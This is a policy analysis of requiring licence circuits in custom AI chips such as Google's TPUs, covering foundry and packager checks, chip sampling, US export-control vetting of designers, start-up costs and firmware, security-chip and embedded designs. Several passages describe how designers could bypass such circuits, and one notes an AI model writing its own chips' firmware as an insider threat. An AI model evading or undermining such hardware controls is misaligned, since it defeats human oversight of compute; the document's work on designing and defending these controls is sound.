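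The Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that a contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and that even a chip's speed is hard to judge from that file.

A law could override any contract clause that prevents the required check. Customers would still worry about their secrets, since a foundry also works for their competitors. The check should therefore be as narrow as possible. A program that searches for one known pattern and reports only whether it found a match would reveal much less than an engineer studying the whole chip.

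For such a search, a certifying body could approve a fixed layout for the licence circuit, down to the individual shapes. Each manufacturing process would need its own version, because a layout for TSMC's 5-nanometre process cannot be used directly in a Samsung factory. The design house would copy the approved layout into its chip unchanged. The foundry's software would then search the final file for exact copies, before the foundry makes its own small corrections to the shapes for printing.

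An exact match would show that the circuit was present and that nobody had altered its internal logic. If the public key was hardwired, the match would also confirm that the chip accepted signatures from the right authority. If the chip used Petrie's thousands of security blocks, matching would show how many there were, and computers are well suited to searching for thousands of identical patterns.

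A foundry could find the approved circuit pattern in a design even if the circuit doesn't control the chip. A designer could put 10,000 copies of the circuit in one corner of the die and leave their outputs unconnected. If the foundry also checked for a connection, the designer could connect them to a few spare arithmetic units that the chip never needs. The designer could also have the circuits control the main units but add a second set of wires that carries data around the circuits. Or a hidden setting could make the chip ignore a refusal.

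Ruling out these tricks requires knowing which parts of the chip do the arithmetic and how data leaves them. Software can reconstruct a list of transistors and connections from a layout, and design houses routinely compare that list with their own circuit diagram before they order a chip. A reviewer with the diagram could set every licence circuit to "refuse" and test whether any useful result could still get out. This would be a large job for a chip with tens of billions of transistors and would require the designer's cooperation. A foundry normally has neither the diagram nor a commercial reason to challenge a major customer.

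Separating the review from the check at the foundry would make more sense. An independent reviewer could examine the full design, then sign a digital fingerprint of the final layout file. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file, and changing even one shape in the layout produces a different number. The foundry would calculate the fingerprint of the file it received and refuse the order if that fingerprint did not match the signed one. The foundry would not have to judge what the chip does, and it would learn nothing new about the design.

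The foundry could apply the same procedure to Google, Nvidia and an unknown start-up. It could use the transistor count to identify which orders need a certificate, and the reviewer could certify the TPP at the same time as the licence circuit.

Late design changes are the main practical difficulty. Designers often correct mistakes after testing the first samples, sometimes by altering only a few layers of wiring. Each correction would change the fingerprint and need a new signature. Reviews that took months would delay every new accelerator, but cursory reviews could let a designer add a bypass as a minor correction, since a few wires may be enough.

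### What packagers could attest

Under the January 2025 rule, a packager's statement covers only the transistor count and, for the higher limits, whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. A mandate could also require the packager to confirm that it had joined each die to no more dies than the certificate allowed. In designs with a separate guarantee processor, the packager could also confirm that it had installed one in every package.

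Packagers usually test finished chips too, so they could switch on every chip, rather than a sample, without a permission and record whether it computes. However, they typically use test programs that the designer supplies, and the factory must be able to test the arithmetic units before the chip leaves. A test mode that ignored the licence circuit would allow those tests, but it would also give the designer a way to bypass the circuit unless the factory permanently disabled the mode afterwards.

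It is unclear how far a regulator could trust these statements. The bureau and other agencies vetted the 24 approved packagers case by case, using public sources and other information available to the government. New applicants have to describe their ownership, keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. This process is meant to find companies that will report a transistor count honestly, and it does not test whether they can judge a licence circuit.

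The packager's records would be useful even without that skill. A foundry could report how many good dies it sent out, and the packager could report how many it received, used and scrapped. A gap between the two reports would suggest that somebody had sent dies to a packager outside the system.

### Sampling finished chips

An inspector can check finished chips without relying on the foundry, the packager or the designer. The January 2026 rule on exports to China already requires a laboratory to pick a sample of chips and test their performance. Under a mandate, the inspector would take chips from data centres as well as from shipments, because a hyperscaler may never sell its custom chips.

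The required sample is small if the cheating is on a useful scale. When a fraction p of the chips is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Google had 100,000 TPUs of one model, and 10,000 of them were made with a second set of masks that left out the licence circuit. A random sample of 29 TPUs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one without the circuit. If only 1,000 lacked it, the sample would need about 300 TPUs for the same chance. These numbers assume that an inspector has access to the whole fleet and chooses the chips. They would not hold if Google chose the chips or kept the 10,000 in an undeclared building.

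The quickest test is again to switch on each chip without a permission. Testing more chips would not make a hidden bypass easier to find, because every chip would behave correctly during the test.

Finding a hidden bypass in the silicon requires taking chips apart and photographing their layers, as Petrie proposes. If the reviewer has kept the certified layout file, the laboratory can compare the photographs with it, which is easier than working out an unknown design. Chips printed from the same masks should have the same circuits, so checking a few from each production run may be enough. Google pays roughly $4,000 for a v6e, so destroying 29 would cost about $116,000, and the laboratory work would probably cost more than that.

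A match between the photographs and the approved layout would show that the foundry had made the chip the reviewer approved, but it would not reveal a bypass that was already in that layout.

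## Certifying design houses, including start-ups

If a certified layout already contains a bypass, the design house either put it there or overlooked it. A licensing mandate therefore has to cover design houses as well as their chips, and "certification" can refer to either. A regulator can vet a company by asking who owns it, whether it has followed the rules before and whether it is likely to tell the truth. A reviewer can also approve a particular design after examining its circuits. A mandate needs both checks, because an honest company may submit a faulty design, and a dishonest company whose design passes review one year may submit a rigged one the next. The US government already vets design houses for its export rules.

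### The list of approved designers

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security named 33 approved designers, whose statements about a chip's speed are enough to overcome the presumption that foundries must otherwise apply. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Nvidia and AMD. Cerebras is the only AI chip start-up on it. Because the presumption applies to all advanced logic chips, the list also includes Tesla, Boeing, Sony and the payments company Block.

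These companies presumably did not have to apply, since the rule that named them also introduced the application procedure. Agencies on the End-User Review Committee, a government body that also vets foreign buyers, looked at each company's export record, ownership, headquarters, trade in chips and ability to prevent misuse of computing resources. They also considered whether the company had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips. The committee is supposed to use the same factors when it later adds or removes companies.

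A design house that is not on the list can apply if it has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. It must describe its ownership and record-keeping and certify that it will follow the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* also requires it to give every name it trades under and a physical address; a post office box is not enough. The committee may want to visit the company, and it considers the company's business relationships and its home country's export controls.

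Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo cannot apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects such companies to come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Any other company that is refused can apply again, and the government may still license exports of its chips.

An approved designer can also lose its listing. The statements in its application count as continuing promises, so it must promptly report any material change. Any committee member can propose a removal, and the bureau can suspend or revoke a listing in whole or in part. If a designer starts to cause concern, the bureau can impose reporting duties on it without removing it.

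Besides the presumption, approval affects a licence exception that lets private companies move fast chips between countries for development, production or storage. The January 2025 rule restricted this exception so that it covers the fastest category only if the designer is approved or authorised. A design house without either status may therefore have trouble getting its unfinished chips from the foundry to the packager.

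### Authorised designers and the moving deadline

The bureau could not vet every design house before the rule took effect, so it gave provisional trust to a much larger group. An authorised designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that the US treats as partners in export control. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The bureau reasons that the partner governments share its interest in stopping diversion, and it says designers from these places provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

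In return, the designer supplies information to its foundry, which reports it to the bureau every quarter. The report lists the designer, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantities sold. The report for February to April is due by 31 May, so a chip sold in early February may not appear for almost four months. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about the designer and the other parties to the deal, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it goes ahead.

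Starting on 13 April 2026, the original rule would also have required designers to apply for approved status, and would have ended their provisional status 180 days after they applied. Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. The bureau wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

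The December date appears to stand, since National Law Review describes the November 2026 changes for designers without mentioning a new deadline. The list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes in *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*, may have grown beyond the original 33. In April the bureau expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

It is less clear when the 180 days begin. The January 2025 rule counts them from the day a designer applies. By that count, a company that applied on 1 September 2026 would lose its provisional status on 28 February 2027, while one that waited until 31 December would keep it until 29 June. A company that applied in June 2026 and had received no decision would lose it as soon as the deadline passed. The wording of the April notice suggests that the 180 days may start at the deadline instead, which would at least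 not disadvantage companies that apply early.

It is also unclear what happens to a start-up that applies in 2027. The April notice says applications "must be received by December 31, 2026", but the January 2025 rule seems to give later applicants 180 days as well. A licensing mandate that copied this scheme should make both points clear.

### The November 2026 changes and Israel

The new licence requirement covers chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. It does not affect the large companies on the approved list, but it can block a product from a design house in an ineligible country.

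Suppose start-ups in the Netherlands and Israel each design an accelerator as fast as an H100, and TSMC makes both. Neither company is on the approved list. The Dutch company can be an authorised designer if it supplies the information for TSMC's reports. The Israeli company cannot, because Israel is outside both groups of partner countries. Holland & Knight singles out Israel for this reason and expects designers there to face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The firm sells advice on rules like this one, but its conclusion follows directly from the country test.

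The Israeli start-up can still apply for approval. But it gets no provisional status while it waits, so TSMC needs a licence to ship the start-up's chips. An Israeli team that belongs to Nvidia or Amazon could presumably rely on its parent's listing.

Companies had little time to prepare because the bureau released the rule only three days before it took effect. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, but that does not seem to help a designer whose wafers were still in the factory.

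### From export vetting to a mandate

A government can enrol designers through their foundries instead of searching for every start-up that plans to make an accelerator, since each will eventually need a foundry. The quarterly reports already contain most of the information a mandate would need. If the foundry added each chip's design certificate number, a regulator could keep a running count of the chips that should contain a licence circuit.

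But approval under the export rules means only that the government expects a company to describe its chips truthfully. The company may not know how to build a licence circuit or want one to work. Approval also does not show what Alphabet would do if the law required it to stop training Gemini while a competitor might still be working.

A mandate should therefore not simply adopt the existing list. All 33 companies would have to apply afresh, and approval would have to bring more scrutiny. Foundries now file the quarterly reports for authorised designers but not for approved ones, so TSMC may have to report to the bureau a few thousand chips made for an unknown start-up but not, under this duty, a million TPUs made for Google.

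When vetting a design house, a regulator would still consider ownership, but it would also ask whether the design house or its parent runs covered chips, and whether it will let inspectors read its architecture documents. A named executive should have to sign the company's declarations. Company approval would then give the regulator someone to hold responsible, access to records and a status it could withdraw, but it should never replace examining a chip.

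Withdrawing that status would be a credible threat against a start-up but much less so against Google. Removing Alphabet from the list would stop the manufacture of all new TPUs, including those for its outside customers, and a regulator would hesitate to do that over a disputed circuit. The bureau's power to partially suspend a listing is more useful. For example, a regulator could refuse to certify the next TPU model but allow production of the current one to continue. Neither step would affect chips already in data centres.

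The country test is the part of the model least suited to a mandate. Export controls are meant to keep Chinese design houses out of advanced foundries, but a mandate would work better if those foundries accepted them as customers. If TSMC made a Chinese company's accelerator with a certified licence circuit, the chip would stop during a pause like any other chip. If TSMC turned the company away, it might go to a Chinese foundry that checked nothing. The US may well prefer to deny China the chip, as current export rules would, but it would then give up the chance to pause that chip later.

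The conflict is easier to resolve for Israel. There is no obvious reason for a mandate to treat an Israeli design house differently from a Dutch one, as long as inspectors can visit the company and a local court will enforce the company's duties. If a mandate copied the country lists from the export rules, Buterin's complaint about trusting one side and not the other would be justified.

### Who answers for a TPU

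Vetting companies is straightforward when one company designs the whole chip, but a TPU has at least two designers, Google and a design-service company such as Broadcom or MediaTek.

Under the export rules, it hardly matters which of them counts as the designer, because all three companies are on the approved list. The question matters more for the chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom, since OpenAI was not among the original 33 companies on that list. The January 2025 rule added five definitions to the export regulations, including ones for foundries and packagers, but none for designers. If Broadcom counts as the designer, OpenAI would seem not to need approved status of its own.

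A mandate must settle that question. Otherwise, a company could avoid vetting by hiring an approved design-service company while still controlling the architecture, where a bypass is easiest to plan.

For a TPU, the applicant should be Google. It decides what the chip can do, will own most of the finished chips, and would gain most from bypassing the licence circuit. Google also remains constant when it moves work from Broadcom to MediaTek or Marvell. If two of these firms produced different layouts of the same architecture, each layout would need its own design certificate, but Google would answer for both. The choice of applicant should not depend on who places the order with TSMC, because the companies can change that by contract.

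Broadcom would also need approval, because its engineers could add a bypass without Google's knowledge or at Google's request. But its approval should cover only its own work, not that of an unapproved customer.

No single company knows enough to vouch for the whole chip, so each should sign for the part it controls:

| Statement | Who signs |
|---|---|
| This is a complete list of the chip's arithmetic units, operating modes and data routes | Google |
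| The layout contains what is on the list and nothing else that can compute | Broadcom |
| This purchased block has no undeclared test port or data route | The block's supplier |
| No useful result can leave the chip unless the licence circuit allows it | Google and Broadcom |
| The factory used the certified layout | TSMC |

A pause depends on the fourth statement. Google may not know every change Broadcom made to the wiring, and Broadcom may not know what every unit is for. Requiring both signatures would force them to compare what they know before the chip is made, and would prevent either company from saying afterwards that it had relied on the other.

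Suppose an inspector finds a forgotten test port in a TPU after Google has installed 500,000 of them, and the port lets data out when the licence circuit has refused permission. The fault may lie in Google's architecture, Broadcom's layout or a block bought from another company. The companies could argue in court for years, and a regulator cannot wait that long, so Google should have to deal with the problem at once and then recover its costs from whoever caused it. If someone hid the port deliberately, any penalty should fall on that person and company, regardless of the contracts.

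Compensation does not repair the chips, so if nobody can close the port with software or disable it permanently, the operator still has to remove them or supervise them in some other way. Google is the operator of the TPUs in its own data centres, but customers operate the ones it has sold. Those customers had no part in the design, so Google should have to replace their chips.

Google could afford to do this, but a start-up might be bankrupt before anyone found the defect. A regulator could ask small designers for insurance or a financial guarantee, although insurers have no record of licence-circuit failures on which to base a price. Either requirement would be another cost that falls hardest on the smallest companies.

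### What vetting costs a start-up

By official estimates, vetting a company under the export rules takes little work. For the April 2026 extension, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated 38 extra hours of work for 75 extra requests, or half an hour each, and another 385 hours of paperwork in connection with 20 more approved designers, or about 19 hours each. Half an hour is probably too low for a company that hires an export lawyer. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, vetting would cost far less than designing an advanced chip.

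A mandate would add the cost of adapting and reviewing each design. This cost depends little on how many chips the company makes. Suppose it is $5 million. Google could spread it over the 729,000 v6e chips that Epoch estimates for a single quarter of 2025, or about $7 a chip. A start-up that made 5,000 chips would pay $1,000 a chip. The true cost could be much higher or lower, but at these volumes the start-up would still pay about 146 times as much per chip.

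Waiting for a certificate may hurt a start-up more than the fee does. A start-up that spends $3 million a month on salaries and rent needs $18 million to survive a six-month wait. It may also have booked manufacturing capacity far in advance. If certification is late, Google can perhaps use its slot at TSMC for an older TPU, but a start-up with one product has nothing else to make. Its investors may also be waiting for a working chip before they provide more money.

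Raising that money can complicate the application. Under the export rules, a company must promptly report any material change, even while its application is under review. Start-ups sell shares to new investors every year or two, so their ownership changes much more often than Boeing's. A mandate would need to specify which changes matter. An application should go back to the start if a new investor gains control, but not if one takes a 3 per cent stake.

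The history of the deadline suggests that delays are a real risk. The bureau gave companies almost 15 months to apply, from January 2025 to April 2026, and then added more than eight months, partly to give itself more time. Many designers probably saw no reason to hurry while provisional status required no application. But the bureau also needed extra time to decide whether companies were honest, and having to approve licence circuits as well would not make its job easier.

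Companies already on the list avoid this wait, and some of the vetting factors favour them, such as a long history of buying advanced chips, which a new company cannot have. The application rules soften this by accepting credible plans, and Cerebras is on the list, so a specialised AI chip company can qualify. But a customer choosing between two untested accelerators may well prefer the one whose designer already has permission to ship.

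Design-service companies could also profit from start-ups that could not afford their own compliance departments. Such a start-up might hire Broadcom or Marvell, which would already have approval and a licence circuit that worked on the right manufacturing process. That could be cheaper and safer than doing the work alone, but it would give a few companies, some of them partners of the start-up's largest competitors, a strong influence over who could enter the market.

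Industry comments provide some evidence on these burdens, though every commenter has a stake in the outcome. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wrote the January 2025 rule in response to public requests for clearer guidance on checking a chip's performance. Clear guidance is particularly valuable to foundries, which can look up a name on a list far more easily than they can work out a chip's performance, though a list may not be good for companies that are not on it.

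The bureau will accept comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, almost three weeks after the application deadline. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations. Designers without approval have reason to emphasise the worst delays, and approved designers have little reason to complain about delays that mostly affect their competitors. The bureau could settle much of the argument by publishing how long applications take and how many it refuses.

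### Exemptions, provisional approval and a free circuit

A small-volume exemption would let a start-up test its chip, and perhaps supply a first customer, before it paid for a full review. The limit should be in TPP, because a limit on the number of chips would favour wafer-sized designs. A limit of 12 million TPP per company, the figure in the November data-centre rule, would allow about 750 chips as fast as an H100, or roughly a dozen wafers if every die works.

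One loophole is to create more companies. Someone who wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s without licence circuits would need about 133 exemptions, which would take a lot of shell companies for one secret project, though buyers already use some to evade export controls. A regulator could make this harder by counting all designs with the same ultimate owner together and treating near-identical designs as one. It should also bar exempt chips from large data centres, so that nobody could gather them in one place to train a frontier model.

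With these limits, the exemption would weaken a pause very little. If 50 start-ups each used their full allowance, the exempt chips would equal about 37,500 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A one-off allowance would be safer than an annual one, because an annual one would let exempt chips accumulate.

Provisional approval is riskier under a mandate than under export controls. It works tolerably well for export controls because the bureau can end a designer's status and stop its next shipment. Under a mandate, a company could use its provisional period to order all the chips it would ever need. If the chips' licence circuits turned out to be useless, withdrawing its approval would not stop any of them. A company whose status had expired might also transfer the design to a new firm and start again.

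Provisional status should therefore apply only to the company, not to the design. A start-up could begin work with a foundry while the regulator was still checking its owners, but the foundry could not make more covered chips than the small exemption allows until a reviewer had certified the layout. The regulator could also limit the number of chips until it had finished vetting the company.

The 180-day clock would also need to start later. Designing an advanced chip usually takes more than a year, which should leave enough time to vet the company while it works on the design. But if the clock starts at application, a company that applies early will lose its provisional status before it has anything to manufacture. Starting the clock with the first foundry order would remove most of the waiting without giving anyone more time to make chips.

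A government or an industry group could also help by paying for a reference licence circuit, preparing a version for each major manufacturing process and letting any design house copy it for free. Petrie's security blocks are small enough to make this plausible, and the open-source roots of trust OpenTitan and Caliptra could provide some of the parts. A start-up would not need its own cryptography specialists, and a reviewer would see the same circuit in every chip.

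However, the circuit is probably the cheaper part of the work. The start-up would still have to connect it properly, and a reviewer would still have to look for ways to bypass it. A flaw in a widely used reference circuit could also unlock chips from dozens of companies at once. Google and Nvidia might avoid this problem by using their own circuits, but those might have worse flaws that fewer outsiders had looked for.

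Public money would therefore probably do more good if it also paid for reviews of small companies' designs. A charge on every covered chip could raise this money, so that the largest designers would pay the most. Charging $30 on each of 8 million TPUs, the low end of Ming-Chi Kuo's forecast for 2027, would raise $240 million. At the illustrative price of $5 million each, that would pay for 48 reviews. The companies paying the charge would object to financing their competitors, and the regulator would have to turn away start-ups that wanted a free review for a chip they had no serious plan to make.

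## Building and testing the licence circuit when the designer is also the user

A reviewer assessing the design of a new TPU has to decide whether its licence circuit would stop Google, the company that built it. Most published designs for chip licensing began as a defence against smugglers and thieves, who have to break into a finished chip, whereas Google would already have the blueprints.

### The designer-as-user threat model

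Suppose a cloud company buys H100s from Nvidia, while Google installs its own TPUs. The same jobs fall to different parties. (Firmware is the low-level code that a chip loads when it starts.)

| | H100 in a customer's data centre | TPU in Google's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the licence circuit | Nvidia | Google and a design-service company |
| Signs the chip's firmware | Nvidia | Google, presumably |
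| Runs the servers | The customer | Google |
| Has to stop in a pause | The customer | Google |

Nvidia wants to please its customers, but it would be risking its own business for a benefit that went mostly to them, whereas Google would keep the whole benefit.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might attack a system and with what resources. In Petrie's threat model for embedded off-switches, the main attacker is a secret outside project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He also considers dishonest designers and manufacturers, but as one danger among many.

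Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closer to the case of a custom chip. For domestic regulation, they treat AI developers as "covert adversaries", companies that might break a rule if they expected to get away with it. Such a company would probably tell only a few trusted employees about the violation, since any of them could report it. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars falsely pass emissions tests. The comparison suits custom chips well because Volkswagen built the product that the inspectors tested. It also suggests that fear of whistleblowers is not enough to prevent this kind of cheating.

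The AI model could also be an insider. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for considering only unauthorised people, and argues for controls below the level that a frontier model can reach. If Google's own AI systems helped write TPU firmware, a check in that firmware would not meet this standard.

Other threats are smaller when the designer is also the user. Google can't hide its identity, and it has assets that a court can seize. It also has little reason to tamper with 100,000 finished chips if it can change the design before TSMC makes them. Much of the research on chip licensing concerns enclosures that detect drilling or probing. For chips in Google's own buildings, a regulator would do better to spend money on reviewing designs and controlling keys than on these enclosures. Enclosures matter more for the TPUs that Google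 sells, or for chips that a foreign government might seize.

### Three places to put the check

In January 2024, two research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published reports on hardware controls for AI chips. RAND looked for technical features that could justify exempting a chip from export controls. As Ansari describes it, RAND's "offline licensing" would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks some processor features until the customer licenses them. The CNAS report proposed similar mechanisms and, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, also proposed that users report data on their processing to the manufacturer.

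*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops offline licensing into a detailed firmware design. A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that allows one named chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The firmware checks the signature, records the licence's number so that nobody can use it twice, and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

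The design needs three features: a check that the manufacturer signed the firmware, protection against reloading older versions, and a small memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. An update could then add the licence check to chips already in data centres, which is impossible with a circuit built into the processor. If Google's older TPUs have the same features, a mandate could cover them too.

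The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and only the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. Nvidia's customers can't forge that signature, but Google could itself sign new TPU firmware with a different key. Petrie warns that a thief or a disloyal employee might misuse a chip maker's signing key, but with a custom chip, the company being restricted already holds that key.

He also accepts that firmware is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a flawed release can remain usable on chips that have not been updated since. The permanent memory may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences, while weekly licences for five years would need about 260. The chip could instead request a fresh permission each time it starts.

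*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends firmware controls, and says they are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to achieve perfect security. That aim is reasonable against smugglers, because each failure unlocks only a few chips, but Google could unlock its whole fleet with a single new firmware release.

A separate security chip, such as the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, can keep the keys out of the designer's control. In one version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions have to pass through the security chip. The accelerator can remain a black box, so Google would not have to explain every part of the TPU, and a reviewer could concentrate on a small chip with a public design. Another company could make the security chip. The network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest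 of the data centre, is a promising place for it because operators can already swap in controllers from other makers.

The accelerator must be useless without the separate chip, in case somebody leaves that chip out. The enclosure around both must resist tampering while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. For now, the only working FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use and does not license anything.

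*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes another external device, which disables or slows an AI system's processors when a trusted monitor sends it a 64-byte encrypted message. This could help a company control its own AI model, but it would be much less effective against the company itself, which runs the building and could block the message. A licence avoids that problem because the chip stops if no message arrives.

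In the embedded design, Petrie would scatter security blocks across the processor. He would build them from known parts, including a signature-checking circuit of fewer than 9,000 logic gates, but he reports no prototype of the whole design. Even Google could not replace the blocks' hardwired public key after manufacture.

The blocks would make the data centre depend on the authority from day to day. Every restart would need new permissions, because the blocks' allowances start at zero. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Not all of them would have involved a restart, but a slow reply from the authority could hold up a large training run.

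A fleet of 5.4 million TPUs, the number Epoch AI counted by September 2025, would also need 54 billion signatures a week if each chip had 10,000 blocks. That is about 90,000 a second, which is too many for an official to sign by hand with a key kept in a safe and would require a large automated service.

| Design | Who could change the check in a TPU | What exists | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
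| Firmware | Google, by signing new firmware | A paper design; the H100 appears to have the necessary features | Relies on the chip's maker |
| Separate chip | Whoever holds its update keys | A prototype that measures power | Someone has to install and protect it |
| Embedded circuit | The designer before manufacture, nobody afterwards | A paper design | Takes years to deploy, and mistakes are permanent |

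Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when manufacturers begin serious work. They based part of that estimate on how quickly new Nvidia generations replaced old ones, so TPUs could take more or less time.

In the meantime, Ansari suggests adapting the performance counters that chips already have, but only for domestic rules and cooperative operators. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them. For Google's own TPUs, the regulator could not assume that Google was cooperating, because that is what it would be trying to verify.

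In the firmware and embedded designs, a licence covers a set amount of work, so an idle chip may keep its permission. A separate security chip could use either a cycle counter or a secure real-time clock, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator could save up unused time with a counter. A mandate meant to start a pause on a known date would need licences that expire on a set date, which requires a clock the operator cannot change.

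### Why a root of trust is not a licence circuit

The large cloud companies already put security hardware in their servers. Google's root of trust, Titan, does the same kind of job as the open-source designs OpenTitan and Caliptra. According to Petrie and Aarne, Amazon's Nitro system moves security-sensitive work onto a network card, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Other companies do something similar but publish less about it.

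Suppose a TPU contained a root of trust that Google controlled:

1. At the factory, Google permanently stores its public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the chip.
2. When the power comes on, the root of trust reads the first piece of firmware and checks Google's signature.
3. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece, and so on.
4. The chip can then sign a report of what it has loaded, which engineers call attestation.

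The root of trust protects Google from an intruder who tries to load altered code. But if the law required a licence check in the firmware, the root of trust would accept any version Google signed, with or without the check. The signature establishes only who approved the code, so it can't be used to verify that the code does what the law requires.

Attestation would help a regulator find out which version a chip had loaded, provided Google did not control the key that signed the report. But the report would not stop the chip from running that version. Petrie and Aarne make the same point about trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can produce evidence about the software inside them. A developer can run other software without those protections. Ansari recounts that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in these environments, including Intel's SGX, so their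 evidence may be unreliable.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the accepted licence-signing key is the governing authority, so custody of the key is a basic assumption of the whole system. With a custom chip, authority also depends on who can change which key the chip accepts. If Google can change this for the TPU, Google is the authority, however carefully an international body guards its own key.

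One remedy is to require two signatures on the firmware, one from Google and one from the certifying body. Petrie and Aarne describe a general version in which a device accepts an update only if enough members of a fixed group have signed it. Google could then not fix an urgent security fault until the certifying body had signed the repair. To limit the delay, the second signature could apply only to the small program that checks licences, as long as nothing else on the chip could alter or skip that program. Hardwiring the check avoids the problem but makes the check impossible to repair.

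### What design approval would have to show

Before a foundry could make a covered chip, the chip's designer would have to show a reviewer that the design includes the licence circuit, that the chip's computing depends on that circuit, that the owner cannot replace the key, and that the finished chips will match the approved design.

The licence circuit's presence is the simplest thing to check, since a foundry can search the layout for a known pattern. If the circuit is on the processor die rather than in a separate part, every die printed from the same masks will contain it, so nobody can quietly leave it out of some of the chips.

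To prove dependence, the reviewer needs a limit on what the chip can do without a permission. RAND's limit of 1 per cent could still leave a large company with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is nearly 16,000 H100s, about as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The slowed chips would work together much less well than 16,000 H100s at full speed, because the same computing power would be spread over a hundred times as many chips. Still, a limit close to zero would be safer for a company with so many chips.

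FIPS 140, a US certification scheme for hardware that stores cryptographic keys, is a precedent for outside testing. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar process for the guarantee processor. They counted only four devices with the highest FIPS rating, from two companies. Such a certificate would cover only the security chip, so someone would still have to show that a TPU with tens of billions of transistors could do nothing useful without that chip.

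The reviewer has to confirm that the chip accepts only the authority's public key, and not a separate key for factory tests or repairs. Petrie suggests adding some blocks that rely on secrets shared between the chip and the authority, in case somebody breaks the usual kind of signature. These blocks suit merchant chips better than custom ones, because Google may be able to learn the secrets if its contractor loads them. The authority would have to load them itself. The public-key blocks contain no secret, so they are a better basis for custom chips.

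A hardwired public key also limits how the authority can respond if the matching private key leaks, because nobody can change the public key in millions of finished chips. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches to limit the damage, and requiring several parties to cooperate in signing. He also wants some blocks to use signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break.

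Finished chips would be compared with the approved layout using the sampling described earlier. An authority could also rehearse a shutdown by choosing one hall of a data centre at random, letting the permissions there expire, and watching whether power use fell. Google would lose some hours of work in that hall, and both sides would learn how long a stop and restart take. The rehearsal would require permissions for particular machines, because with Buterin's universal signature it would stop every chip in the world.

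### A common circuit or a performance standard

A law could require every designer to copy one approved circuit. Or it could require a result, such as that a chip without a permission runs at no more than 0.1 per cent of its rated TPP, and let each designer choose how to achieve it.

A shared circuit would be cheap to develop. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source guarantee processor that other companies could build into their hardware would take 10 to 40 person-years, or $4 million to $16 million at an assumed $400,000 per person-year. Google, Amazon and Nvidia could each afford to develop their own, but they may have more trouble finding skilled reviewers than funding. A reviewer who already knows the shared circuit can concentrate on how it connects to the rest of the chip, whereas a reviewer of a private circuit has to learn it from the people whose work is under review.

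If every company used the same licence circuit, one flaw could compromise all their chips. Letting each company design its own would limit the damage, but one failure could still free an entire frontier developer from the licensing limits, since DeepMind runs on TPUs. Variety within each chip would be better. Petrie proposes giving each chip several kinds of security block with different signature methods, so that one mistake would not unlock it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three guarantee processors from different makers could vote on each decision, though they warn that using several makers may also make sabotage easier.

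Unusual architectures are the best argument for a performance standard. Some proposals would seal many accelerators in one enclosure, with a few spares to replace any that fail. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where one failed chip in the grid causes routing problems. A rule written around Nvidia's racks would burden Google for no safety benefit. A wafer-sized chip keeps much of its data on the wafer, so a guard outside the chip could control less than blocks built into it.

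An embedded circuit also suits cheap custom chips better than a separate security chip does, because it takes a small share of the die whatever the chip's price. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases and 5 per cent if regulations required it. Five per cent of the chip's price alone is about $1,250 for a $25,000 H100 but only $200 for a $4,000 TPU v6e. A separate security chip with its own enclosure could easily cost more than $200.

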